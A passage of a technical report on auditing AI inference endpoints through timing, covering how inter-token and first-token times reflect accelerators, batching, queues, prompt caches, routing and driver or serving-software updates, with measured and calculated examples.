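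Telling the H100 from the H200 is harder still, because the H200 was only 6% faster in these runs. Repeated runs on one local GPU varied by less than 1.5%, so the difference is clear when the auditor controls the machine. But run times for Mistral 7B through the API varied by 4 to 6%, partly because the answers differed in length. Calculating the expected speed wouldn't reliably tell the chips apart either, because Fadel Argerich and colleagues found a median error of 8.5% for unfamiliar chips, which is larger than the difference.

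### Matching a curve instead of one speed

In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in November with a better-controlled test. They compared the API for Mistral Small, a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, with 15 local setups. The local setups used two H200s, four H200s or four H100s, each with batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The researchers began every prompt with random characters to avoid the cache and subtracted an estimate of the network delay.

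They used prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and answers of 500 to 2,000, then fitted the same formula to each setup:

$$t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 I^2 + \beta_3 O + \beta_4 I O,$$

where $I$ is the number of prompt tokens and $O$ the number of output tokens. The terms with only $I$ describe prefill. $\beta_3$ is the time per output token when the prompt is very short, and $\beta_4$ is how much each extra prompt token adds to it.

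The pair of H200s with a batch of one came closest to the API, but the two were not very similar:

| Time per output token | Mistral's API | Two H200s, batch of one |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 10,000 tokens | 6.8 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Prompt of 100,000 tokens | 7.9 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Prompt of 200,000 tokens | 9.2 ms | 11.1 ms |

Over the full range of prompt lengths, each extra prompt token slowed the H200s about three times as much as it slowed the API. This may be because Mistral spreads the KV cache over more chips, stores it in fewer bits, or uses different attention software. An auditor who tested only prompts of about 118,000 tokens, where the two lines cross, would have missed this difference and found a perfect match.

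The average distance from the API (the root mean square over all combinations of lengths) was 1.9 seconds, for requests that typically took about 15 seconds. Raising the batch size from one to two on the same H200s increased the distance to 5.0 seconds. In the four-chip setups with a batch of one, replacing H100s with H200s changed the distance only from 3.4 to 3.5 seconds. Batch size therefore seems to have mattered far more than the choice between H100s and H200s.

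A search for the closest setup always returns one, just as a closed-set classifier always returns a label. Krupp and colleagues call the closest setup a "workload equivalent" and use it to estimate the API's energy consumption. They no longer present it as the provider's hardware, and they note that different hardware can produce similar timing.

### One model name on several kinds of chip

Even a perfect method may not match a model to a single kind of chip, because the same model may run on several. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults suggests that at least two of them can serve the same model through one API. On 25 August, a configuration error on the TPU servers behind the company's own API corrupted some answers from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic describes these servers as one group among several platforms, so other requests for the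 same models presumably went to other chips.

An endpoint that serves the same model on both GPUs and TPUs produces a mixture of inter-token times, as does a provider that diverts some requests to a smaller model. Suppose 70% of requests run on GPUs at 20 milliseconds per token and 30% on TPUs at 14. The average is 18.2 milliseconds, which matches neither chip, and the answers' timings form two clusters. An auditor whose reference recordings came only from GPUs would wrongly suspect that another model had answered some of the requests.

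The provider can also change the share of requests sent to each kind of chip without changing any model or chip. If it splits the requests equally, the average falls to 17 milliseconds.

Repeating the test may not reveal every kind of chip in use. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky". After one request reached the wrong type of server in August 2025, follow-up requests were likely to reach the same server. If routing between chips works in a similar way, 50 messages in one conversation might measure only one kind. Starting new conversations from several accounts would give the auditor a better chance of measuring the others. No published study seems to have timed Claude separately on its three kinds of chip, so nobody outside the company knows how far apart the clusters would be.

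OpenAI sells some of this variation as a feature. In August 2026 it previewed Ultrafast, a tier for its GPT-5.6 Sol model that runs on very large processors from Cerebras. According to OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, this tier produces up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as many as the standard one. The tier's name doesn't identify the chip, however. Ultrafast for the newer GPT-6 Astra runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, at up to eight times the standard speed, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

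Two kinds of chip can work on the same answer. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a production system in which AMD GPUs handle prefill and Cerebras chips handle decode. On 14 November, Cerebras turned it on for a shared endpoint running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the company reports no loss of decode speed. An auditor who monitored only inter-token times would therefore have missed the new hardware, and one who combined prefill and decode times to identify a single chip would have been measuring two. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gimlet, a cloud company, also sends different phases of a request to different kinds of chip.

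A provider that claims to use "H100s" should say whether it means every chip that handles the request. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell which mixtures of chips would make the claim false.

### Chips far faster than GPUs

Timing works much better for separating GPUs from chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself. Cerebras makes one from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. The other main example is NVIDIA's Groq 3. Each Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM at about 150 terabytes per second, 45 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but holds only 500 megabytes, so a model has to be spread over dozens of chips. Racks of these chips, sold as Groq 3 LPX, went into full production in August 2026, according to *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026).

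Published speeds show how large the difference is. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) and a price comparison, *Gemma 4 31B API Pricing & Speed* (2026), give figures for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

| Model | Served by | Tokens per second | Time per token |
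|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | 1.0 ms |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fastest GPU cloud | about 146 | 6.8 ms |
| Kimi K2.6 | Median provider | about 43 | 23 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 | 0.3 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cerebras | 882 | 1.1 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B | Venice | 86 | 12 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B | CoreWeave | 61 | 16 ms |

The Groq and Cerebras tests of Gemma used prompts of 100,000 tokens. The two cloud providers' speeds come from separate measurements, probably with shorter prompts, which would favour the cloud providers.

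Adding more GPUs wouldn't match the Groq system's speed. Erdil estimates that the exchanges between GPUs in the first 18 layers alone would take as long as the Groq system takes to generate a whole token, and a model of Gemma's size has many more layers. Speculative decoding could make up part of the difference in speed.

A customer can notice such a gap without precise timestamps. Network jitter can easily exceed one millisecond and hide the times between individual tokens, but a 1,000-token answer from Kimi K2.6 takes about one second to generate on Cerebras and about seven seconds on the fastest GPU cloud.

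To identify the accelerator from fast answers, the auditor still has to be sure of the model. An H100 could in theory produce about 1,300 tokens per second with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, so a provider could imitate Cerebras speeds by serving a model that small, although the quality of the answers would reveal the substitution. Slow answers are weaker evidence, because a long queue or a deliberate speed limit can slow any chip.

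GPU speeds overlap too much for this test to tell them apart. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* shows that H100s and a rack of GB300s can both give each user 40 tokens per second, although the GB300 rack has 20 times the total throughput at that speed.

### Clock skew behind a load balancer

Clock skew differs even between identical machines, so it might offer a way around these overlaps. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to measure it at an AI endpoint. Whether it could work depends largely on which machine writes the timestamps.

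A simple load balancer forwards each connection to one of several servers and leaves the server's timestamps unchanged. By comparing connections, the customer might find several clock skews, one for each server. A proxy instead accepts the customer's connection itself and opens a separate one to the server. The customer receives only the proxy's timestamps, so measuring them for longer wouldn't reveal anything about the server's clock. Commercial endpoints often use proxies to decrypt requests, check accounts and choose a server.

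Even without a proxy, many servers would be hard to tell apart. *Web Tracking* (2015), a review of ways to recognise devices, reports that many machines share the same skew, especially if they synchronise their clocks over the network, as data-centre servers usually do. Identification accuracy was 57.66% or 87.65%, depending on how large a difference still counted as a match. *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (2020) describes research in which skews clustered near zero, weren't completely stable and could be faked. A server may also send no timestamps. Windows has left them off by default since Windows 7, according to *From IP ID to Device ID and KASLR Bypass (Extended Version)* (2019).

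Streamed answers are also short. Two clocks that differ by 5 parts per million drift apart by only 50 microseconds during a ten-second answer, which a timestamp in whole milliseconds can't show. After an hour the difference would be 18 milliseconds, but the auditor would have to keep one connection open to one server for that long.

The accelerator has its own clock, and *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5* (2015) proposes measuring a GPU's clock skew against the CPU's clock, using web page code that runs on the device. An API customer can't run code on the provider's server, so they would have to find the skew in the inter-token times. A clock error of 50 parts per million changes a 20-millisecond interval by one microsecond, but in Alhazbi and colleagues' recordings, intervals on a single machine typically varied by about 0.6 milliseconds. Averaging about 360,000 tokens would reduce the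 random error to one microsecond, but one extra request in the batch could shift the average by much more.

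## How load, queues and caches change the signature

The accelerators behind an endpoint serve many customers at once, so the gaps between an auditor's tokens depend partly on other customers' requests. Most of the signatures described so far came from servers with a fixed or very light load. On a commercial endpoint, the load changes from minute to minute, and the auditor can't see it.

### Continuous batching

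In the simplest form of batching, the server processes a group of requests together and starts the next group when the longest answer is finished. Part of the accelerator is idle once the shorter answers are done. With continuous batching, the server reselects the batch at every decode step, replacing each finished request with a waiting one while the others continue.

Providers have a strong reason to batch requests. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), fixed batches produced 27 times as many tokens per second as running them one by one. Switching to vLLM, which uses continuous batching, multiplied throughput by another 20, although vLLM also differs from the simpler software in other ways.

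Each step produces one token for every request in the batch, so all of them wait for the same step. The chip reads the weights once per step for the whole batch, but every request has its own KV cache to read. If $n$ requests each have $c$ tokens of context, and the cache takes $k$ bytes per token, then

$$t_{\text{step}} \ge \frac{W + n\,k\,c}{B}.$$

For the 70-billion-parameter model, $k$ is about 0.33 megabytes, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes about 1.3 gigabytes. With 8-bit weights, the formula gives these step times:

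| Requests in the batch | Two H100s | Two H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 ms | 7.4 ms |
| 6 | 11.6 ms | 8.1 ms |
| 32 | 16.7 ms | 11.7 ms |
| 68 | 23.8 ms | 16.6 ms |
| 161 | does not fit | 29.3 ms |

These are bandwidth-only estimates. They leave out launch overhead and the exchanges between chips, so real steps take longer.

H200s with 32 requests in the batch would send each customer tokens at about the same pace as H100s with six. The last two rows show roughly the largest batches that fit in memory. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) points out that memory limits the batch size, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes while an H100 has 80. A provider that filled the memory of both chips would therefore give its customers slower tokens on the H200, the newer chip.

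Load can also make a smaller model's timing match a larger one's. Llama-3-8B in 8 bits would need about 1.3 milliseconds per step on the two H100s with one conversation in the batch. With 121 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, it would need 10.6 milliseconds, the same as the 70-billion-parameter model with one conversation.

*SiFAR* (2026) explains that mixture-of-experts models slow down more because a larger batch also activates more experts. By Erdil's formula for the share of experts in use, an H100 needs 2 milliseconds to read North Mini Code's weights for one request, about 3 milliseconds for two requests and about 12 milliseconds for 16 requests.

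### Measured slowdowns

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) sent bursts of 8 or 56 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on a single NVIDIA A6000. With long answers, the larger bursts doubled the average time per token from 28 to 56 milliseconds and tripled the server's total output. The bandwidth formula gives similar times of 26 and 52 milliseconds, assuming 16-bit weights and an average context of about 2,900 tokens.

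Much of the slowdown occurred before the load reached about 28 simultaneous requests. In samples without any prompt processing, the time per token was about 29 milliseconds with seven or eight requests running, 47 milliseconds with about 28, and 59 milliseconds with about 55.

The formula fails badly in another test. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) ran a 4-bit model of about 70 billion parameters, with prompts of about 512 tokens and answers of 256.

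| Simultaneous requests | Time per token, slowest 5% | Time to first token, slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 ms | 0.8 s |
| 8 | 82 ms | 6.1 s |
| 16 | 131 ms | 11 s |
| 24 | 190 ms | 37 s |

Going from one request at a time to 16 added 72 milliseconds per token. The conversations were so short that the extra caches should account for only about 5 of those milliseconds. Most of the rest probably comes from processing other users' prompts. A prompt took roughly three quarters of a second to process even on an otherwise idle GPU, and at 16 requests a new one started every two seconds, so prompts would take up more than a third of the GPU's time.

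A more detailed calculation can be quite accurate when the load is known. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) predicted total answer times in 28 H100 tests, including some of Llama 3.3 70B at different batch sizes, with an average error of 5.4%. But the user has to enter the batch size, which an outside auditor doesn't know.

### Other people's prompts

On the two H100s in the running example, a new prompt of 20,000 tokens takes at least 0.8 seconds to process. If the server processes it all at once, every other request in the batch waits that long for its next token. The median inter-token time of those requests hardly changes, but each recording contains one very long gap. The gap raises the standard deviation and the burstiness, and the classifier by Alhazbi and colleagues uses both.

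Many servers avoid the long gap with chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces and processes each one alongside a decode step. With pieces of 512 tokens, the same prompt becomes about 40 steps of roughly 20 milliseconds each. No single gap stands out, but for almost a second the other customers' tokens arrive about half as fast. If long prompts are common, chunking lengthens the typical gap instead of adding a few extreme ones.

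A provider can also run prefill and decode on separate machines. Other customers' prompts then no longer interrupt decoding, so the inter-token times become steadier, but the prefill machine has to send the KV cache to the decode machine. For a 2,000-token prompt, the cache is about 0.66 gigabytes, which takes about 13 milliseconds to send over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. The customer sees this delay either before the first token or between the first and second, depending on when the server sends the first token.

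An auditor who compared only average step times might mistake the switch to separate machines for an upgrade to a faster accelerator. Comparing the fastest steps before and after the switch would help distinguish the two, because prompts never interrupted those steps.

### Queues and routing

Before prefill, a request may have to wait for a place in the batch. For a simple server that handles one request at a time, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, the average wait is

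$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s,$$

where $s$ is the average service time and $\rho$ the share of capacity in use. At 50% of capacity the wait equals one service time, and at 90% it equals nine. Batching servers don't follow this formula exactly, but they have a similar sharp bend. In *LLMRunner* (2026), response times for medium-length prompts rose steeply once the rate passed about 53 requests per second. Where the bend lies depends on the hardware and the software. *Bench360* (2025) usually found it between 16 and 32 simultaneous users on NVIDIA's A10 and L4, while an A30 running vLLM continued to scale up to 64. An auditor could only use this difference by overloading the endpoint.

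Queueing affects the time to first token far more than the time between tokens. In the test by Barazandeh and colleagues, going from 8 to 56 requests increased the average wait from 0.14 to 5.8 seconds, about 40-fold, while the time per token only doubled.

A provider can shorten the wait for the first token by admitting more requests to the batch, but each later token then takes longer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) describes this trade-off, with the time per token rising from about 0.08 seconds at 1,000 simultaneous requests to 0.48 seconds at 10,000. A short time to first token therefore doesn't prove that the batch is small.

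Large services run many copies of a model, called replicas, and a router assigns each request to one of them. Replicas under different loads run at different speeds, so speed varies more between answers than within them. Some routers also prioritize replicas that already have the beginning of the prompt in their cache. An auditor who repeats one prompt may then measure the same replica every time and underestimate how much the endpoint's speed varies. Some serving systems can also move a request to another machine partway through an answer, which could change the speed at that point.

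A gateway can also spread requests over several companies. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), routing DeepSeek-V3.2 requests among providers raised the average speed by about 90% over the official endpoint. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, but the result illustrates how much speeds differ between providers offering a model under the same name.

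### Commercial endpoints over hours and days

In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same questions to several commercial endpoints every hour for five days in July 2025 and limited answers to 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-405B at Together AI took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to answer. On one of the days it was faster than Llama-3.1-70B from the same provider, so anyone judging size by speed that day would have taken the larger model for the smaller one.

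Some endpoints varied less. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 3.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B. With only about 120 calls per model, a few extreme delays can produce a figure as high as 135%. The coefficient for the same Llama model was 43% from South Carolina and 106% from Utah.

Bian and colleagues measured only total times, so their data can't show whether the slow answers waited in a queue or were generated slowly. On OpenAI's priority tier, which costs more, GPT-4o's average time fell from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds and the variation in its times fell from 26% to 16%. An auditor could pay for priority to get cleaner measurements, but those measurements might not apply to the standard tier, which could run with larger batches or on other machines.

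The best hour for measuring depends on where the provider's customers are. Li and colleagues found the fewest requests between 6 and 8 a.m. Beijing time and the most between 3 and 4 p.m. (7 to 8 a.m. UTC). In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), which covers another service, traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings in UTC and lower overnight and at weekends. A global provider may also send requests to whichever region has room, according to *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), so the server may be busy during the auditor's local night.

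Batches may stay just as large when demand falls, because a provider can switch off some replicas and keep the rest as full as before. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes the software that serves Alibaba's models and reports hourly averages for three applications over a week. The software can add replicas when latency rises and remove them when demand falls. Demand rose every day and fell every night, but the average time per token stayed below 20 milliseconds and the average time to first token below 2 seconds. These are only upper limits on hourly averages, so the speed could still have varied a good deal below them.

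A signature also needs recordings from many days. One extra day, as in Alhazbi and colleagues' test, covers only a small part of the loads an endpoint goes through in a month. Li and colleagues compared the first observed week after a model's launch with the last week of their three-month study. For several models, the time to first token had fallen, while generation speed was stable or higher. They attribute this to providers tuning their systems, but a drop in demand after the launch could have the same effect.

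### Prompt caches

A stored prompt can shorten the time to first token even when the load stays the same. In August 2024, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*) sent prompts of 200 to 2,000 tokens to 11 services and then repeated them. Seven services began answering the repeated prompts sooner, typically by several hundred milliseconds. The researchers used a high temperature and checked that the answers differed, which ruled out the services resending stored answers.

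The time to first token grew almost linearly with length for new prompts but was the same at every length for cached ones. On the two H100s, each additional 1,000 tokens should add at least 35 milliseconds. If the prompts were already cached, an auditor estimating prefill speed would measure almost no increase and conclude that the chip was impossibly fast.

How often the auditor runs a test can also affect the timing. At OpenAI and Anthropic, stored prompts expired after about five minutes without use, so a test repeated every minute would have hit the cache and an hourly test would have missed it. Starting each prompt with new random characters prevents the auditor's text from matching a stored prompt. If the provider puts its own instructions before the customer's text, those can still come from the cache, but this shortens every measurement by about the same amount and cancels out when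 the auditor compares two prompt lengths.

Some services also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question means nearly the same thing as an earlier one. The model does not run for that request, so the time to first token and the inter-token times contain no information about the model or chip.

Caching is easiest to see on a quiet server. *CacheSolidarity* reports that as load rises, batching and queueing delays hide the timing difference between cached and new prompts. Auditors who test during quiet hours to avoid other customers' traffic therefore need to be especially careful about caching.

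#### Defences that change the timing

The time to first token can reveal whether someone else recently sent a similar prompt, so researchers have designed ways to hide the timing difference. OpenAI may have changed something after Song and colleagues reported the problem. By December 2024 the difference was no longer stable, although the API still indicated that the cache was working.

Mirage, a system Yan and Zhang presented in November 2026, adds delay only when a customer seems to be guessing a stored prompt. It counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, the first continuation passes without delay, and a second in quick succession triggers the protection. In a test with Llama-3-8B, a first visit took 150 milliseconds, the same as without Mirage, while a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds.

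An auditor who sends many prompts with the same opening and different endings behaves just like an attacker. Once the protection is on, Mirage holds back the first token until at least a target time calculated from recent requests that missed the cache. It estimates their time to first token as $a + bL$ for a prompt of $L$ tokens, then adds an allowance for unusually slow cases, a safety margin and a small random delay.

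Mirage's target still grows with prompt length, so comparing two lengths gives some information about prefill speed, though the safety margin inflates the result. But the fastest answers no longer approximate those of an idle server, because Mirage sets the target near the slowest 3% of recent cache misses. Even the auditor's fastest measurement therefore includes delays that other customers experienced. The auditor can still use the inter-token times, since Mirage leaves them unchanged.

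Mirage is a research prototype built on SGLang, and Yan and Zhang report no commercial deployment. A provider that used it would have an innocent reason for an unexpectedly slow first token.

### What load changes least

#### The fastest steps

Other customers' requests can make a decode step longer but not shorter, so the fastest steps over a week should come closest to the speed of the model and chip alone. Measurements on an otherwise idle server can be very repeatable. In *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), the median time to first token over three runs stayed between 53.8 and 54.0 milliseconds with vLLM, and between 57.9 and 58.3 with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. With 32 simultaneous requests, the two programs' times differed by a factor of 5.75 on the same type of GPU.

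Jitter makes the single shortest gap unreliable, so an average over about 100 tokens is more reliable. If each packet's arrival varies by 5 milliseconds, the average of 99 gaps has an error of about 0.07 milliseconds. The auditor can calculate this average for every stretch of 100 tokens and take the fastest few per cent.

This works only if the batch is sometimes nearly empty. On a popular endpoint that may never happen, particularly if the provider removes replicas at night. The fastest steps then correspond to an unknown minimum batch, and the auditor again has to distinguish six requests on H100s from 32 on H200s. The batch must be even emptier for mixture-of-experts models, since a single extra request could slow North Mini Code by half. If the endpoint uses several kinds of chip, the fastest steps describe only the fastest kind. Chen's rented H100s also ran at very different speeds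 in different sessions, even with no other requests.

Heavy load can slow a server's token generation, but it can't push it past the speed limit for an empty batch. Steps faster than that limit can therefore refute a claim about the model or hardware at any time of day, unless the provider uses speculative decoding.

#### Growth with context length

The auditor can also measure how much a longer prompt slows down decode. If the auditor's conversation has $c$ tokens and everyone else's conversations in the batch have $S$ tokens altogether, the bandwidth formula becomes

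$$t_{\text{step}} \approx \frac{W + k\,(c + S)}{B}.$$

Comparing a short context $c_1$ with a long one $c_2$ gives

$$t(c_2)-t(c_1) = \frac{k\,(c_2-c_1)}{B}.$$

The weights and the other customers' conversations cancel out of the difference. If the auditor knows $k$ from the claimed model's published dimensions, they can calculate the total bandwidth from the difference, regardless of how full the batch is.

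Llama 3.1 70B suits this test because it accepts prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, and its key-value heads have the same number and size as in the running example, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Adding 100,000 tokens of context should lengthen each step by 4.9 milliseconds on two H100s and by 3.4 milliseconds on two H200s. The auditor needs long prompts because the growth in context during an ordinary answer has too small an effect. On the two H100s, 1,000 extra tokens would add 0.05 milliseconds per step. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) similarly describes the time per output token as relatively constant, with only a mild increase in computation as an answer gets longer.

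The cancellation requires $S$ to be the same in both measurements. If other customers' conversations grow by 30,000 tokens between the measurements, the step time on the H100s rises by 1.5 milliseconds, as much as the difference between the two kinds of chip. The auditor should therefore alternate short and long prompts within a few minutes and repeat the comparison many times. Even then, a long prompt takes up memory that other requests would have used, so it may reduce the batch size and offset part of its own effect.

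A provider may also send long prompts to different machines, as Anthropic did in 2025 with separate servers for longer inputs. Comparing the timing of short and long prompts would then mix the effect of context length with that of the hardware.

How much generation slows as the context gets longer also depends on how the provider stores and reads the cache. Storing the cache in 8 bits per value instead of 16 halves the slowdown, and so does doubling the number of chips that share the cache. In models that use linear attention in most layers, only the other layers' caches grow with the context, so the slowdown may be too small to measure over the internet.

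## What driver and serving-software changes do to the signature

A software update can change an endpoint's timing for weeks or months, even if the load, model and chip stay the same. With wireless cards, the driver sometimes affected the signature more than the hardware did. An auditor of AI endpoints needs to know how large such changes are, because they could mistake an update for a different chip or model.

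The table lists the layers of the serving stack, roughly from the chip outwards. The entries in the last column are expectations based on how each layer works, not measurements.

| Layer | What it does | Likely effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware | Start work on the GPU and limit its power | Speeds up or slows down every step |
| Compute libraries | Supply ready-made routines, such as those in NVIDIA's CUDA | Speeds up or slows down every step |
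| Matrix and attention kernels | Carry out the model's arithmetic | Matrix kernels affect every step, attention kernels mostly those with long contexts |
| Inference engine | Runs the model and manages its memory | Changes both the speed and the shape of the distribution |
| Scheduler | Chooses which requests run together | Changes the shape, and the time to first token |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights in fewer bits | Shortens the part of each step spent reading weights |
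| Speculative decoding | Produces several tokens in one step | Changes the shape, depending on the text |
| Streaming code | Packs tokens into packets | Changes only the packets |

Two updates that save the same amount of time can change the signature differently. Suppose the gaps between tokens average 20 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 2. If an update makes everything twice as fast, both numbers halve and the burstiness stays at −0.82. If it instead removes 10 milliseconds of fixed overhead from every step, the average also falls to 10, but the standard deviation stays at 2 and the burstiness rises to −0.67. A classifier that doesn't use absolute speed would fail to detect the first update but might detect the second.

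### Driver updates

Massed Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, tested a driver update in isolation in 2024. It ran Llama 3.1 8B on one NVIDIA L40 with driver versions 550 and 560, using two versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's TGI engine. The table shows averages over five runs, with the gap between the H100 and H200 for comparison.

| Change | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only, TGI 2.2.0, one request at a time | 24.2 ms | 24.2 ms | 0% |
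| Driver only, vLLM 0.5.5 | 84.8 ms | 75.3 ms | −11% |
| Driver only, vLLM 0.6.0 | 55.5 ms | 54.9 ms | −1% |
| vLLM 0.5.5 to 0.6.0, old driver | 84.8 ms | 55.5 ms | −35% |
| H100 to H200, calculated for 70 billion parameters | 10.4 ms | 7.3 ms | −30% |
| H100 to H200, measured by Krupp and colleagues for Mistral 7B | 5.1 ms | 4.8 ms | −6% |

Updating the driver would have cut the time per token by 11% for a customer of the server with vLLM 0.5.5, more than the measured difference between an H100 and an H200. Massed Compute nevertheless concludes that driver updates have no impact on performance, because total throughput rose by about 2% at most. Load probably amplified the effect on time per token. The test sent ten requests a second regardless of the server's speed, so a slightly faster server would have finished its answers sooner and had fewer of them in the batch.

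Drivers seem to matter more when a chip is new. CloudRift's *Benchmarking LLM Inference on RTX 4090, RTX 5090, and RTX PRO 6000* reports that with driver 570.86.15, the RTX 5090 performed about as well as the older RTX 4090, but with driver 575.57.08 it was significantly faster in every vLLM test. CloudRift gives no figures for the change. An auditor who tested before the update could have mistaken the 5090 for a 4090.

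Neither company changed the GPU's firmware, which helps set its clock speeds and power limits. Lowering the processor's clock should slow prefill more than decode, since decode mostly waits for memory.

No published study seems to have retested a language model's timing signature after a driver update. The 2024 figures are averages, so they show how much a signature might change but not whether a classifier would still recognise the model.

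### Libraries and kernels

Published tests rarely change only the compute library. Lambda, a cloud company, credits an upgrade from CUDA 12.9 to 13.1 with up to 9% more throughput for Llama 3.1 8B on eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. However, Lambda also used a newer version of the serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, and the older result came from another company's server with the same GPUs. The gain could come from CUDA, the engine or other differences between the servers.

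Kernels can have a much larger effect, mainly through launch overhead, which leaves fast GPUs idle. Software can reduce this idle time by starting to set up each kernel before the previous one has finished. DataCenterNews lists this among NVIDIA's recent techniques and reports the company's figure of up to five times better low-latency performance on the GB200 after four months of work on TensorRT-LLM.

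TileRT, an engine for NVIDIA GPUs, goes further and compiles the whole decode process into a single kernel that stays on the GPU. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) compares it with conventional engines running GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens:

| System | Precision | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s with TileRT | 8 bits | 340 | 2.9 ms |
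| Fastest conventional result, on the newer GB300 | 4 bits | 181 | 5.5 ms |
| Fastest conventional 8-bit result, on the newer B300 | 8 bits | 114 | 8.8 ms |

An auditor who ranked these chips by speed would put the oldest one first. TileRT also changes the shape of the timing distribution, because each decode server handles only one request at a time and other customers' requests can't lengthen its steps. Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT to serve the fast versions of their models on GPUs they already had, so a sudden threefold increase in speed doesn't prove that a provider has bought new chips.

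A new attention kernel would distort an estimate of memory bandwidth made by comparing short and long contexts. If the kernel reads the KV cache more efficiently, each extra 1,000 tokens of context adds less time, and the estimated bandwidth rises even though the chip is the same.

### Engines and schedulers

Successive rounds of MLPerf give repeated measurements on the same hardware. In April 2026, NVIDIA compared results for its GB300 system with those submitted six months earlier:

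| Model and test | Earlier, tokens per second per GPU | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 times |

In the earlier round, the GB300 had beaten its predecessor, the GB200, by only 25% in the DeepSeek-R1 server test and 45% in the offline test, according to NVIDIA. Six months of software work therefore raised throughput more than the newer chip had. In September 2026, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reported further software gains of up to 1.6 times over the April results.

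These figures are total throughput, so customers may not have seen faster answers. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that throughput for the same model on the same type of chip rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU between April and June 2026, while each user still received about 50 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' comparison of the H100 and H200, the newer chip raised throughput only 1.8-fold, though that test used a different model.

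A customer who measured only the average would have seen 20 milliseconds per token in both months. But the June version used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own next few tokens. Tokens could then arrive in small clusters, which could change the distribution of gaps between tokens without changing the average.

Software for a newly released model improves especially fast. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* follows one such model on an AMD GPU, starting the day after the model's release. Over the next 26 days, the speed for each user rose from 2.4 to 9.4 tokens per second, so the time per token fell from about 417 to 106 milliseconds. The changes included 4-bit weights as well as faster kernels, so only part of the gain came from running the same calculation more efficiently.

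A provider can change its engine's settings without installing new software. In *InferenceBench* (2026), an automated search for better settings made token generation about 15 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. Commercial providers have presumably done much of this tuning already, so an auditor should rarely see a change that large.

A change in scheduling or routing can speed up one part of an answer and slow down another. Lambda tested BLAZE, which steers some ambiguous tokens in a mixture-of-experts model away from overloaded experts to other experts. On the same eight B200s, the 99th-percentile time to first token fell from 2.9 to 2.0 seconds, while the 99th-percentile time per token rose from 9.6 to 10.3 milliseconds. An auditor who saw prefill get faster and decode get slower might suspect a different chip. BLAZE also changes which weights process some of the tokens, so a strict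 contract would have to specify whether the result still counts as the same model.

#### A signature tested on another engine

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, come closest to testing whether a signature survives a change of serving engine. They tried to identify the model behind a web-browsing AI agent from its clicks, scrolls and key presses. In one test, they ran three open models on both vLLM and SGLang. A classifier that used only the timing of these actions had an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.85 when trained on one engine and tested on the other, and about 0.94 when trained on both. Guessing would give roughly 0.33.

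The timing signature survived better than the speed differences between engines might suggest. But the interval between two clicks includes taking in the page, deciding what to do and carrying out the action, so it depends less on the engine than the interval between two tokens does. Three models are also easier to separate than 10 or 20. The test suggests that including several engines in the reference recordings would help.

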